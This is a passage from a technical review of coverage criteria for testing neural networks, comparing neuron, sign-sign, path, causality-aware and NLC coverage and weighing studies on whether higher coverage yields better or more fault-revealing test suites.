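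The coverage term's contribution is less clear. Pei and colleagues ran the search on digit images three times with the term and three times without it. The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. It also increased the average pixel difference between the generated images and their starting images by 7% to 30%, which they regard as a gain in diversity. But an image can differ more from its starting image without revealing a different fault, so this is weak evidence that the extra coverage was useful.

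Disagreement between networks is also a limited test, because it can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. It is hard to find when the networks are very similar. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two copies of LeNet-1 whose training sets differed by one image.

### Thresholds and scaling

Pei and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics* shows how much the choice matters. It presents DNNCov, a tool that takes a network with its training and test data, calculates several criteria in one run, and colours each neuron on a diagram by how many tests covered it. The paper's neuron coverage figures for standard test sets, given below, include results for ResNet20, which classifies small colour photos, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway.

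| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.12% | 100% | 67.65% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 85.66% | 100% | 67.65% |
| 0.5 | 30.95% | 74.03% | 99.16% | 61.76% |
| 0.75 | 23.81% | 67.05% | 13.99% | 52.94% |

When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, ResNet20 goes from the highest coverage of the four networks to the lowest, even though the weights and test images stay the same.

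There is no natural threshold above zero, because activations have no fixed scale. Suppose an engineer replaces h1 = ReLU(x1) with ReLU(10·x1) and the output formula with h1/10 − h2. The new network gives the same output for every input, but A and C now give h1 an activation of 10, and neuron coverage at a threshold of 1 rises from 0/4 to 1/4. Any ReLU neuron can be rescaled this way, so coverage at a positive threshold partly measures how the network divides its weights between layers. A threshold of zero avoids this problem but makes full coverage easier for test suites to reach.

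Pei and colleagues dealt with differences in scale by rescaling activations within each layer:

scaled activation = (activation − lowest in the layer) ÷ (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer)

They did this for networks whose middle layers had a different output range from their final layers. The calculation uses the values for one input at a time, so whether a neuron counts as active depends on the other neurons in its layer. Input E's hidden activations of (3, 1, 2, 1) become (1, 0, 0.5, 0). At a threshold of 0, E alone now covers 2/4 of the neurons instead of 4/4, because h2 and h4 were positive but had the lowest values in the layer. The most active neuron gets a 1 however weakly the layer responds. For the input (0, 0), all four activations are zero and the formula divides zero by zero, so the program needs a special rule.

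For these reasons, coverage figures from different studies are rarely comparable. On the full set of 10,000 test digits, Pei and colleagues report 83.6% for LeNet-5 at a threshold of 0.75, against 67.05% in the table above. The two studies used different trained weights and don't seem to have counted the same neurons. Pei and colleagues counted 268, while the percentages in the table fit a total of 258. The difference of ten suggests that the two studies treated the ten-neuron output layer differently.

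### Neurons that stay inactive

TinyTaxiNet's coverage of 67.65% at a threshold of 0 is consistent with 23 of its 34 neurons being active. The other 11 stayed inactive for all 7,386 test images. Coverage alone can't distinguish between the two explanations that *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics* gives for a similar neuron in another network: the network may not need the neuron, in which case the engineer can remove it, or the test set may not have tested it properly.

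Sun and colleagues suggest that a neuron can be seen as redundant if it outputs zero for all the training data. In the example network, h4 meets this condition, but it is redundant only because its outgoing weight is zero. If that weight were not zero, h4 would affect the output for E. A neuron that was inactive in training may therefore matter for the unusual inputs that a tester is looking for.

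Some neurons can't become active for any valid input. If x1 and x2 were pixel values between 0 and 1, their sum could never exceed 3, and h4 would always be inactive. Neuron coverage could then never exceed 3/4, and a tester who didn't know this might keep searching for an input that activates h4.

Coverage of 100% is easier to reach when neurons that are hard to activate are left out, but this also makes the result harder to interpret. Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage on the three LeNet networks in 6.6 to 7.6 seconds, starting from nine images, but they excluded fully connected layers from the measurement. The standard LeNet-5 design has two hidden fully connected layers, with 120 and 84 neurons, so the 100% figure leaves out more than three-quarters of the network's 268 neurons.

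### Saturation

Neuron coverage can also reach its maximum so early that it stops being informative. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics*, neuron coverage and top-k coverage of LeNet-5 reached their highest values after 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. The three criteria based on training ranges rose more gradually. The same study compared sets of 800 digit images that contained between one and ten different digits. At a threshold of 0, neuron coverage was 100% for every set, while most of the other measures were highest for the set with all ten digits.

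Coverage saturates because it accumulates over many images. A neuron that is active for only one image in ten has a 93% chance of being active for at least one of 25 randomly chosen images. *NCCR* (2025), which proposes a robustness measure based on changes in neuron coverage, examined 1,000 images and found none whose own coverage was close to 100%. It argues that images of different classes naturally activate different numbers of neurons, so blindly raising coverage is unreasonable.

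The slower criteria can at least distinguish between larger test suites, but they don't necessarily identify the suites that find more faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) cites research that found little correlation between neuron coverage criteria and test suite quality.

According to Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, Sun and colleagues picked 25 test digits at random, gave each neuron that was not activated a random value between 0 and 0.1, and achieved complete coverage. The April 2019 version of the paper by Sun and colleagues doesn't contain this experiment, although an earlier version may have. It states only that a few inputs from the training data can achieve 100% neuron coverage.

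The second-hand description is also unclear about what was done. If the random values replaced the activations of hidden neurons, full coverage at a threshold of 0 was guaranteed, and the experiment provides no evidence about the images. If "neuron" here meant an input pixel, the test suite was 25 slightly noisy digits, and the result would be evidence of saturation. The general point seems right, but for an assessor who needs a figure, the LeNet-5 result is a better one to cite because it comes with a network, a test set and a tool.

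## Measuring coverage of layers, neuron pairs and paths

Criteria that treat each neuron separately can't show which neurons were active together. In the example network, a test suite containing only input D activates h1, h2 and h3. A suite containing inputs A and B activates the same three neurons, so both suites have neuron coverage of 3/4 at a threshold of 0. But neither A nor B activates both h1 and h2, and the output h1 − h2 depends on both. Similarly, these criteria can't reveal that a suite lacks a photo of a red-nosed clown if other photos activate the same neurons separately.

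Later criteria therefore use larger units: pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, combinations of neurons within a layer, paths through the network, or whole layers. There are far more pairs, combinations and paths than neurons, so several of these criteria are impractical for large networks.

### Sign-sign coverage

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a strict form of code coverage that avionics guidance uses for the most critical software. A decision is an expression that determines what the program does next, and its conditions are the true-or-false parts. Each condition must be true in at least one test and false in at least one, and the tests must show that it can change the decision on its own. Sun and colleagues give the example "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

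| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 make every condition, and the decision, both true and false. But all three conditions change between them, so they don't show which one affected the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in a > 3, tests 3 and 4 only in b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 only in c ≠ 4, and the decision changes within each of these pairs.

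Sun and colleagues carry this idea over to networks by treating a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. One covered unit is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Two inputs cover the pair if:

- the first neuron's sum changes sign,
- every other neuron in the first neuron's layer keeps its sign, and
- the second neuron's sum changes sign.

Sign-sign coverage is the share of neuron pairs that the test suite covers. It is stricter than neuron coverage because a neuron whose sum changes sign between two inputs must be active for one of them.

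However, a neuron's value can change while its sign stays the same. In the example network, the second neuron can be the output y. Between A and B, the sum in h3 goes from 1 to −1, while the sums in h1, h2 and h4 keep their signs (the definition counts zero as positive). The output also goes from 1 to −1, so A and B cover the pair of h3 and y. But h3 has an outgoing weight of zero, so it can't affect y. The output changed because h1 fell from 1 to 0 and h2 rose from 0 to 1, and neither counts as a change of sign. If x1 and x2 can't be negative, h1 and h2 never change sign, so no test can cover their pairs with y, even though these two neurons determine the class. MC/DC doesn't have this problem, because a condition can only be true or false, so one that stays true hasn't changed.

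Value-sign, sign-value and value-value coverage are variants that replace one or both sign changes with a large change in value. The tester decides what counts as large. Sun and colleagues required the second neuron's sum to grow by a factor of 2 for sign-value coverage and 5 for value-value coverage, and they admit these choices were experimental.

Random inputs rarely meet such specific conditions, so the tester has to search for inputs that do. Once the tester fixes which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard solver can find the closest second input that covers a given pair. On ten small digit classifiers, this method covered between 86.7% and 100% of pairs. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples. The solver also minimised the distance between the two inputs, so these figures don't show how much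 the coverage criterion helped to find adversarial examples.

The solver is too slow for networks with millions of neurons, so for those Sun and colleagues use a gradient search, which may miss a suitable pair of inputs. Even measuring the coverage of an existing test suite takes a lot of computation, because the tool has to compare inputs two at a time, and a suite of 10,000 inputs has about 50 million pairs. Ren and colleagues estimate that the computation also grows with the square of the number of neurons, and they left the criterion out of their experiments on language models.

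### Combinations within a layer

Ren and colleagues describe combinatorial testing coverage as a count of the patterns of active and inactive neurons that occur in every group of t neurons in a layer. Each pattern is counted separately for each group. With t = 2, each pair of neurons has four possible patterns: both active, both inactive, only the first active, or only the second active.

The four hidden neurons of the example network form 6 pairs, with 24 patterns in total. Inputs A to D cover 15 of them, or 62.5%. Adding D to the suite of A and B increases coverage, because only D covers the pattern in which h1 and h2 are both active. The input (0, 0) would cover the pattern in which both are inactive. Other patterns may be unreachable. For example, h3 can be active while h1 is inactive only if x2 is negative.

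The memory needed depends mainly on t. With t = 2, a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs and 33.5 million on-off patterns, which fit into about 4 MB at one bit each. With t = 3, the same layer has 91.6 billion patterns and needs about 11 GB. The strictest version would require every on-off pattern of the entire network. A network with 268 neurons, like the LeNet-5 that Pei and colleagues tested, could have up to 2^268 patterns, or about 5 × 10^80. Many of these may be impossible, but nobody could list the rest.

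### Importance-driven and neuron path coverage

All the criteria so far count neurons such as h3 and h4, which have no effect on the output. Two others first use layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each neuron contributed to a prediction. This method divides the network's output for the predicted class among the neurons of the previous layer according to what each contributed, then repeats this step back to the input. For input D, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, and the relevance is 2 for h1, −1 for h2, and 0 for h3 and h4.

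Importance-driven coverage uses such scores to choose the most important neurons in one layer. It sorts each chosen neuron's training activations into clusters of similar values. Each unit to be covered is a combination of clusters, one from each neuron. The criterion measures only a few neurons, but the number of combinations still grows quickly. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested the criterion with 12 neurons, which give 4,096 combinations if each neuron has two clusters and 531,441 if each has three. With three clusters per neuron, a suite of 10,000 inputs could cover at most 1.9% of the combinations.

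Neuron path coverage, which Xie and colleagues proposed, follows the important neurons through all the layers. It works in five steps:

1. For each training input, find the neurons in each layer that have the highest positive relevance and together account for more than a set share of the output. The sets from all layers form the input's critical decision path.
2. Sort the training inputs by predicted class, and divide each class into clusters with similar paths.
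3. Merge the paths in each cluster into one typical path, keeping only neurons that occur in a large enough share of them.
4. Find the path of each test input and compare it, layer by layer, with the typical paths for its predicted class. The similarity is the number of neurons that the two paths share, divided by the number that occur in either.
5. Divide the range of similarities from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and count the intervals that contain at least one test input.

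Each covered unit is a range of similarity values to one typical path in one layer. A second version of the criterion compares activation values along the path.

In the example network, if −y is the output for class 0, the critical neuron is h1 for inputs A and D and h2 for B and C. The paths separate the two classes exactly and include neither h3 nor h4. The coverage score is harder to interpret. Every class 1 input that depends on h1 has a similarity of 1 to the typical path, so a tester can cover the lower intervals only with inputs that the network assigns to class 1 by an unusual path. By the published formula, the lowest interval starts just above 0, so an input whose path shares no neuron with the typical one covers no interval in that layer.

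There is good evidence that the paths matter for predictions. Xie and colleagues set the neurons on each training input's path to zero and checked whether the predicted class changed. With the settings they chose for five image classifiers, the paths contained 13% to 41% of the neurons. Setting these neurons to zero changed 95.8% to 100% of predictions, while setting all the other neurons to zero changed 0% to 12.5%. They used the same test to choose the settings, so the figures may somewhat overstate how much the paths matter.

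They also found that a network can reach the same answer through different paths. On a digit classifier, the average similarity between two paths was 0.63 within a class and 0.39 between classes. After they divided each class into four clusters, the average was 0.71 within a cluster and 0.38 between clusters of the same digit, so paths from two clusters of the same digit differed about as much as paths from two different digits.

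Computing the relevance scores and clustering the paths of the whole training set takes the most computation. To keep this manageable, Xie and colleagues used only the first 10 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photos. Importance-driven coverage and path coverage both need access to the weights. Ren and colleagues excluded both from their study, partly because relevance propagation works only for models that classify or predict values, not those that generate text.

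Path-driven coverage, an older criterion, takes even more computation. It counts every route through one neuron in each of several consecutive layers, and every on-off pattern of the neurons on that route. Three layers of 4,096 neurons each have about 69 billion routes and 550 billion patterns.

### Causality-aware coverage

Causality-aware coverage measures how many connections between neurons a test suite covers. A connection counts as covered if the activations recorded on the test suite show that the second neuron depends on the first. Two neurons may rise and fall together only because both depend on something else. According to Ren and colleagues, the method therefore scales down the other neurons that feed the second one, in proportion to their covariance with the first. It then recalculates the second neuron's output and tests statistically whether it still depends on the first.

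Over inputs A to D, h3 has a covariance of 0.375 with y, although it can't affect y. Of the other neurons, h1 accounts for two-thirds of the covariance with h3, and h2 for one-third. The method therefore multiplies h1 by 1/3 and h2 by 2/3. This reduces the covariance between h3 and the recalculated output to 0.167. With enough inputs of this kind, the test could still count the connection as covered. The adjustment reduces misleading correlations but doesn't reliably remove them, so the name "causality-aware" overstates what the method can guarantee.

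The computation requires a covariance matrix for each layer it uses and a test for each connection, and a large language model has billions of connections. Ren and colleagues limited the method to three layers of each model, a number that was enough in previous research on image classifiers.

### Neural Coverage (NLC)

Yuan and colleagues take a layer as the basic unit and measure how widely its activations vary. Their case begins with eight design requirements for a coverage criterion:

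1. It should describe the continuous output of a neuron precisely.
2. It should measure correlations between neurons.
3. It should analyse how the outputs of a layer's neurons are distributed.
4. It should take account of where these outputs are dense and where they are sparse.
5. It should be able to use prior knowledge from the training data.
6. It should allow calculation with matrices, which graphics processors do quickly.
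7. It should be cheap to update when new inputs arrive.
8. It should have no settings that the user has to choose.

They compared twelve earlier criteria against this list and found that none met all eight. Neuron coverage, for example, fails the first and the last because of its threshold. Neural Coverage (NLC), they claim, meets every requirement. For a layer of m neurons:

layer score = (sum of the absolute values of all entries in the covariance matrix) ÷ m²

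NLC is the total of the layer scores. There is no list of units for a test suite to cover, only a number that rises as activations spread out and vary together more strongly. For inputs A to D, the hidden layer of the example network has this covariance matrix:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.1875 | −0.125 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
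| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute values sum to 1.6875, and dividing by 16 gives a layer score of 0.105. Neuron h3 has no effect on the output, but entries that involve it make up 1.0 of the 1.6875, or 59% of the score.

NLC has no settings, but it still depends on scale. Multiplying h1 by 10, and adjusting the output formula to match, raises the sum from 1.6875 to 55.6875.

NLC is fast for a criterion that accounts for correlations. Yuan and colleagues measured 4.4 seconds for 10,000 small photos on a ResNet, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage. Its limit is the memory that the covariance matrices take up.

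NLC also worked well as a guide for generating tests. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly altered photos from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and kept each altered image that raised the chosen criterion. With NLC as the guide, the network misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images produced. With neuron coverage, the search produced only 1,817 images, and the network misclassified 1,063 of them. With random changes, it misclassified 4,730 of 10,000. These results support using NLC to search for errors, but they don't show that its value measures how thorough a test suite is.

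### Why adding a test can lower the score

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim and colleagues argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion in the usual sense. Their first objection is that it isn't monotonic. Adding a test should never reduce coverage, because it can't undo what earlier tests exercised, but it can reduce NLC. When C is added a second time to inputs A to D, the sum of the absolute entries drops from 1.6875 to 1.44. New tests can also lower NLC. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even if those tests are important borderline cases.

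Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, and dealt with this by updating the score only when it rises. In effect, the program discards any input that would lower it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. Suppose that the program applies this rule to the sum for the hidden layer, one input at a time:

| Order | Sum after each input | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 | A and B |
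| C, A, B, D | 0, 1, 1.56, 1.6875 | all four |

The same four tests give a 25% lower final sum in the second order. The rule prevents the score from falling but makes it depend on the order of the tests.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of input order by shuffling the test sets of three image classifiers 20 times. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest NLC as a share of the highest.

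| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

A 10% difference matters more when the scores being compared are close. When Yuan and colleagues ranked test suites for image classifiers, the scores usually differed by a factor of two or more, so the order of the tests is unlikely to have decided the ranking. But for one image-generating model, neighbouring suites in the ranking differed by only 5% and 8%, so test order could have affected their positions. An engineer who wants to know whether a few new tests have improved a suite would have the same problem.

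The second objection is that NLC has no upper limit, so it can't be expressed as a percentage and doesn't show testers when to stop. Yuan and colleagues defended this choice in their original paper, pointing out that the CIFAR-10 training images alone can bring a ResNet to 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, although much of the network's behaviour remains unexamined. They advised developers to raise NLC as far as they can, and took a score that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have explored the network's behaviour almost fully. Kim and colleagues accept that the score can guide test generation, but they don't regard this advice as a usable stopping rule.

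### What the sum leaves out

The third objection is that NLC loses information when it reduces the covariance matrix to a single number. Kim and colleagues compare two matrices for three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, and so do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values of the entries sum to 16 in both matrices, so NLC can't distinguish a chain of three related neurons from one related pair and an independent neuron. Because the matrix is symmetric, the sum also counts each covariance twice but each variance only once.

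Adding up the layers loses further information. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the last layer supplied over 89% of NLC on every network and dataset. In the example network, the output has a variance of 0.6875 and the hidden layer scores 0.105, so the output supplies 87% of the total. Some of this imbalance may come from dividing by m². If a layer has m uncorrelated neurons with a variance of 1, the absolute values in its covariance matrix sum to m and its score is 1/m. A layer of 1,000 such neurons therefore counts a hundredth as much as a layer of 10. Yuan and colleagues set out to include every layer, though one could defend a focus on the last layers because they tend to represent more abstract features.

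### Disputed rankings of test suites

Nobody knows the true coverage of a test suite, so Yuan and colleagues built suites that they believed they could rank, and checked which criteria reproduced the ranking. For diversity, they compared an ordinary test set with two artificial sets made by adding random noise to the same 100 images, one as large as the test set and the other ten times as large. They ranked the ordinary set first, the larger artificial set second and the smaller one last. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, NLC reproduced this ranking, rising by 1.03, 0.47 and 0.05 above its value on the training data. Coverage of 100 sections per neuron rose by 8.5%, 28.4% and 27.0%, which ranked the ordinary set last.

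Kim and colleagues object that diversity has no single definition. Noisy copies of a photo look alike to people but may produce quite different activations. To test this, they compared the distribution of activation values on the full test set with that on artificial sets, using a measure of divergence that is zero for identical distributions. The average divergence was 0.00006 when the artificial set was based on 100 randomly chosen images, and 0.011, nearly 200 times as much, when all 100 came from a single cluster of similar images. How closely an artificial set resembles the full test set therefore depends on which images it starts from.

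This weakens the assumed ranking but doesn't reverse it, since a similar distribution of activations doesn't imply equal variety. The finding that 40 images can represent the diversity of the CIFAR-10 test set adds little, because Kim and colleagues divided the test set into 40 clusters and took one image from each, which guaranteed that every cluster was covered.

The other ranking concerned the ability to reveal faults. Yuan and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples should give higher coverage than ordinary test images because they cause more errors. They also altered 1,000 test images as an adversarial attack would, but without changing the predictions, and assumed that these should give lower coverage than the full set of 10,000. NLC matched the second assumption in every setting. Strong activation coverage violated it on a ResNet, where it rose by 2.3% for one set of altered images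 and by 0% for the full test set.

Kim and colleagues argue that both assumptions rest on confusing coverage with the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a crash may execute far less code than a broad suite that finds nothing. They also doubt that harmlessly altered images are weak tests, because the alterations move images closer to the point where the prediction changes. They checked this with 101 mutants, versions of a network with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set detected 44 and the altered images detected 46. This casts doubt on a ranking based on the assumption that the altered images must be worse tests, though a difference of two mutants doesn't show that they are better.

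### Proposed repairs

Kim and colleagues suggest summarising the covariance matrix by its determinant instead of the sum. The determinant reflects the volume over which the activations spread, and it distinguishes their two matrices, which have determinants of 56 and 48. They acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and doesn't solve the more basic problems. In the example network without h4, adding C again reduces the determinant from 0.0039 to 0.0032.

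With h4 included, the determinant is zero for any test suite that never activates h4, because a single neuron with a constant output makes it zero. It is also zero whenever a suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons would need at least 4,097 inputs to get a value above zero, so the determinant doesn't seem practical for wide layers without modification.

Reporting a separate score for each layer is easier and resembles how code coverage tools report results for each file. It prevents one layer from obscuring the others' results, but two test suites may be impossible to rank if each does better on a different layer. Kim and colleagues recommend that engineers who need a single number put the layers on a comparable scale before adding them up.

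They also want new criteria to be monotonic, independent of test order and usable as a stopping rule. Counting regions achieves the first two, because a region stays covered once any test has reached it. A continuous measure of the volume that the activations fill might do so too, but could be hard to compute. Either approach may force the designer to give up one of the eight requirements. Counting regions, for example, requires someone to choose their boundaries.

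To evaluate coverage criteria, Kim and colleagues recommend building a series of test suites, each containing all the tests in the previous one. A larger suite can't be weaker than the one it contains, so researchers don't have to assume a ranking and can measure how strongly a criterion responds to the added tests. Kim and colleagues also recommend evaluating criteria on many kinds of faults, including developers' programming and configuration mistakes, not only adversarial examples. They suggest using mutants until a comprehensive collection of real neural network faults exists.

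## Whether higher coverage means a better test suite

People who recommend higher coverage may be making any of four claims:

- A test suite with higher coverage finds more faults.
- Higher coverage reflects more varied inputs.
- Coverage helps a program generate useful new tests.
- Higher coverage predicts robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer.

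Each claim needs its own evidence, because a varied test suite can still miss a fault, and coverage might help a search find errors without being a good measure of the resulting suite. Researchers have tested all four claims, and the one about variety is the best supported.

### The novelty problem

Researchers often test the claim about faults by adding adversarial examples to an ordinary test suite and checking whether coverage rises. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, nine studies added error-revealing inputs this way, while five kept the suite the same size and increased the share of such inputs.

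The trouble is that an adversarial example is a new input as well as one that the network gets wrong. Any unfamiliar input can raise coverage, whether or not it reveals a fault. The example network shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the correct answer is class 1 whenever x1 is larger than x2, as in the training data, and that negative values are possible. A tester adds one of these inputs to A, B, C and D:

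| New input | Hidden activations | Predicted class | Correct class | Neurons above their training maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | h1, h3 and h4 |
| (−1, −2) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | none |

The first input, E from the earlier examples, raises neuron coverage to 4/4 and strong activation coverage to 3/4, but the network gets it right. The second input reveals a fault but raises neither measure, because each neuron's value already occurred in training. A criterion that counts pairs of neurons would count the second input as new, since h3 is active while h1 is not, but it would also count new combinations that are harmless.

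The size of the test suite has a similar effect. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured the sign-sign coverage of a seven-layer LeNet on sets of handwritten digits. Coverage rose from 1.9% with 100 images to 11.9% with 6,400, without any attempt to find errors.

A fair experiment therefore needs a comparison group of equally many new inputs, altered in a similar way, that the network still gets right. If coverage responds to faults, it should rise more for the inputs the network gets wrong.

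### Erroneous text against noisy text

Ren and colleagues ran this comparison on transformer language models. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class, and made two altered sets of the same size. For the noise set, they changed characters or words but kept only changes that did not affect the prediction. For the error set, they used three attacks that alter characters, words or both until the prediction changes. In a dataset of paired questions, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not change the predicted class, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did.

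They then added each set to the original texts and measured the increase in coverage. The table gives the increase in percentage points, first for noise and then for errors. Decoder models, such as Llama-2, process text from left to right and are the usual design for generating text. Encoder models, such as BERT, process the whole text at once. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, combine the two designs.

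| Criterion | Decoder: noise / errors | Encoder: noise / errors | Encoder-decoder: noise / errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| 100-section coverage | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

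Boundary coverage does not distinguish errors well from harmless changes. Errors raise it by about 20 points, but harmless typos and word changes raise it by about as much, and on encoder-decoder models they raise it slightly more than errors do.

Ren and colleagues report that the average extra gain from errors is 0.32% in their summary, but 0.28% where they discuss these results. Their full table has 33 comparisons, covering eleven criteria or settings on three types of model, and its rounded entries average 0.23. All three figures are differences in coverage scores, so they are best read as percentage points. All are tiny, and on average, noise alone produced about 95% of the increase in coverage that errors did.

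The extra gain is probably not just chance. Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment on five subsamples and tested 26 of the 33 comparisons for statistical significance. In 16 of those 26, errors raised coverage significantly more than noise did. None of the 16 involved NLC, which can fall when a tester adds inputs. But even a statistically significant difference can be too small to help a tester, who would have to recognize a fraction of a point among the much larger changes from ordinary new inputs.

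The clearest exception is neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 on decoder models, where erroneous texts added more than twice as much coverage as noisy ones. Even this difference may partly reflect novelty, because the attacks kept altering a text until its class changed and may have moved it further from the original than noise did. Comparing erroneous and noisy texts that were altered by the same amount could settle this.

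The models are also old and small for a 2026 study. Five of the six date from 2018 or 2019. ALBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and T5 have between 12 million and 220 million weights, and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. The sixth, Llama-2, dates from 2023 and has 7 billion. Most of the detailed results come from BERT, T5 and Llama-2, trained further for tasks such as sorting news stories into four classes, with texts cut off at 128 or 256 tokens. Ren and colleagues argue that size makes little difference because these three models gave similar results. However, the models also differ in architecture, and three is a small number to infer a trend from. The results may not hold for much larger models, or for problems such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input), which the study leaves for future work.

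### Raising coverage on purpose

Testers who believe in coverage will try to raise it. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined in detail how doing so affects the tests. The results are now historical because they concern image networks from the early years of this research, but the experiment remains one of the most direct tests of coverage as a target.

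They began with two standard adversarial attacks and added a second aim to each:

penalty = λ × (sum over layers of the difference between the layer's activations and a perfectly even distribution)

The penalty is smallest when all the neurons in a layer are equally active. Lowering it therefore tends to activate inactive neurons, and the weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to fooling the network.

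The study used eight networks with between 478 and 563,210 neurons. Four classified handwritten digits, two classified the small photos in CIFAR-10, and two predicted steering angles from road images. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each by varying the attack, its settings, the layers they targeted and λ. At a threshold of 0.2, the method raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% of its original value, but at a threshold of 0.75, coverage of one driving network fell by 16% on average.

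They judged each suite by three properties:

- **Defects found** is the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. For the driving networks, they divided steering angles into intervals of 2 degrees and treated each interval as a class.
- **Naturalness** is how realistic the altered images look, according to two automatic scores from research on image generation. Handwritten digits have no background, so the study left them out here.
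- **Balance of outputs** is how evenly the network's predictions are spread over the classes.

The measure of balance comes from ecology, where researchers use it to describe how evenly a community is divided among species:

evenness = −(sum over classes of p × log p) ÷ log(number of classes)

Here p is the share of predictions that fall in a class. With ten classes, evenness is 1 if each class receives a tenth of the predictions, about 0.30 if two classes receive half each, and 0 if one class receives them all.

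The study reports 64 correlations with neuron coverage for each property. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and Harel-Canada and colleagues call a correlation strong if it is at least 0.7 or at most −0.7.

| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations of any strength |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

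Higher coverage rarely went with a better test suite, and its correlation with defect detection varied widely. At a threshold of 0.2, the correlation on the larger of the two fully connected digit classifiers was 0.76 with one attack and −0.16 with the other. On a 56-layer ResNet, it was 0.59 and 0.52, so a tester who tried only that network could have concluded that coverage works quite well.

The negative correlations probably result from the method itself. The attack is optimized both to raise coverage and to fool the network, and optimizing for coverage makes it less effective at fooling the network. As λ rose from 0 to 1 to 100,000, the average share of images on which the attacks succeeded fell from 65% to 53% to 35%. The experiment therefore shows that raising coverage in this way makes attacks less successful, but not that a suite with naturally high coverage finds fewer faults.

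Raising coverage worsens the other two properties for different reasons. An image that activates every neuron in a layer about equally is unlikely to resemble a real photo, and finding an error on it is less useful if no similar image will occur in practice. Some classes also activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage skews predictions towards those classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the sole objective of test generation, but they don't conclude that it is useless. They compare their result with research on ordinary software that casts doubt on how well code coverage predicts the number of defects found.

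### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

A program can use coverage less forcefully by altering inputs at random and keeping those that raise coverage as starting points for further changes. Coverage then only selects among random changes, and using it this way doesn't require sacrificing other goals of the search.

Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a program that generated 10,000 new texts from 1,000 starting texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. When a new text changed the predicted class, the program saved it as an adversarial example. If the class stayed the same but coverage rose, the program put the text back in the queue to be altered again.

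| Guide | Adversarial examples per 10,000 generated texts |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

In the best result, 20.45% of the generated texts were adversarial examples, compared with 15.89% for the random baseline. The difference is 456 texts, or 4.56 percentage points, which is about 29% more adversarial examples than the baseline found. The study's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but the results table supports the 4.56% in the abstract.

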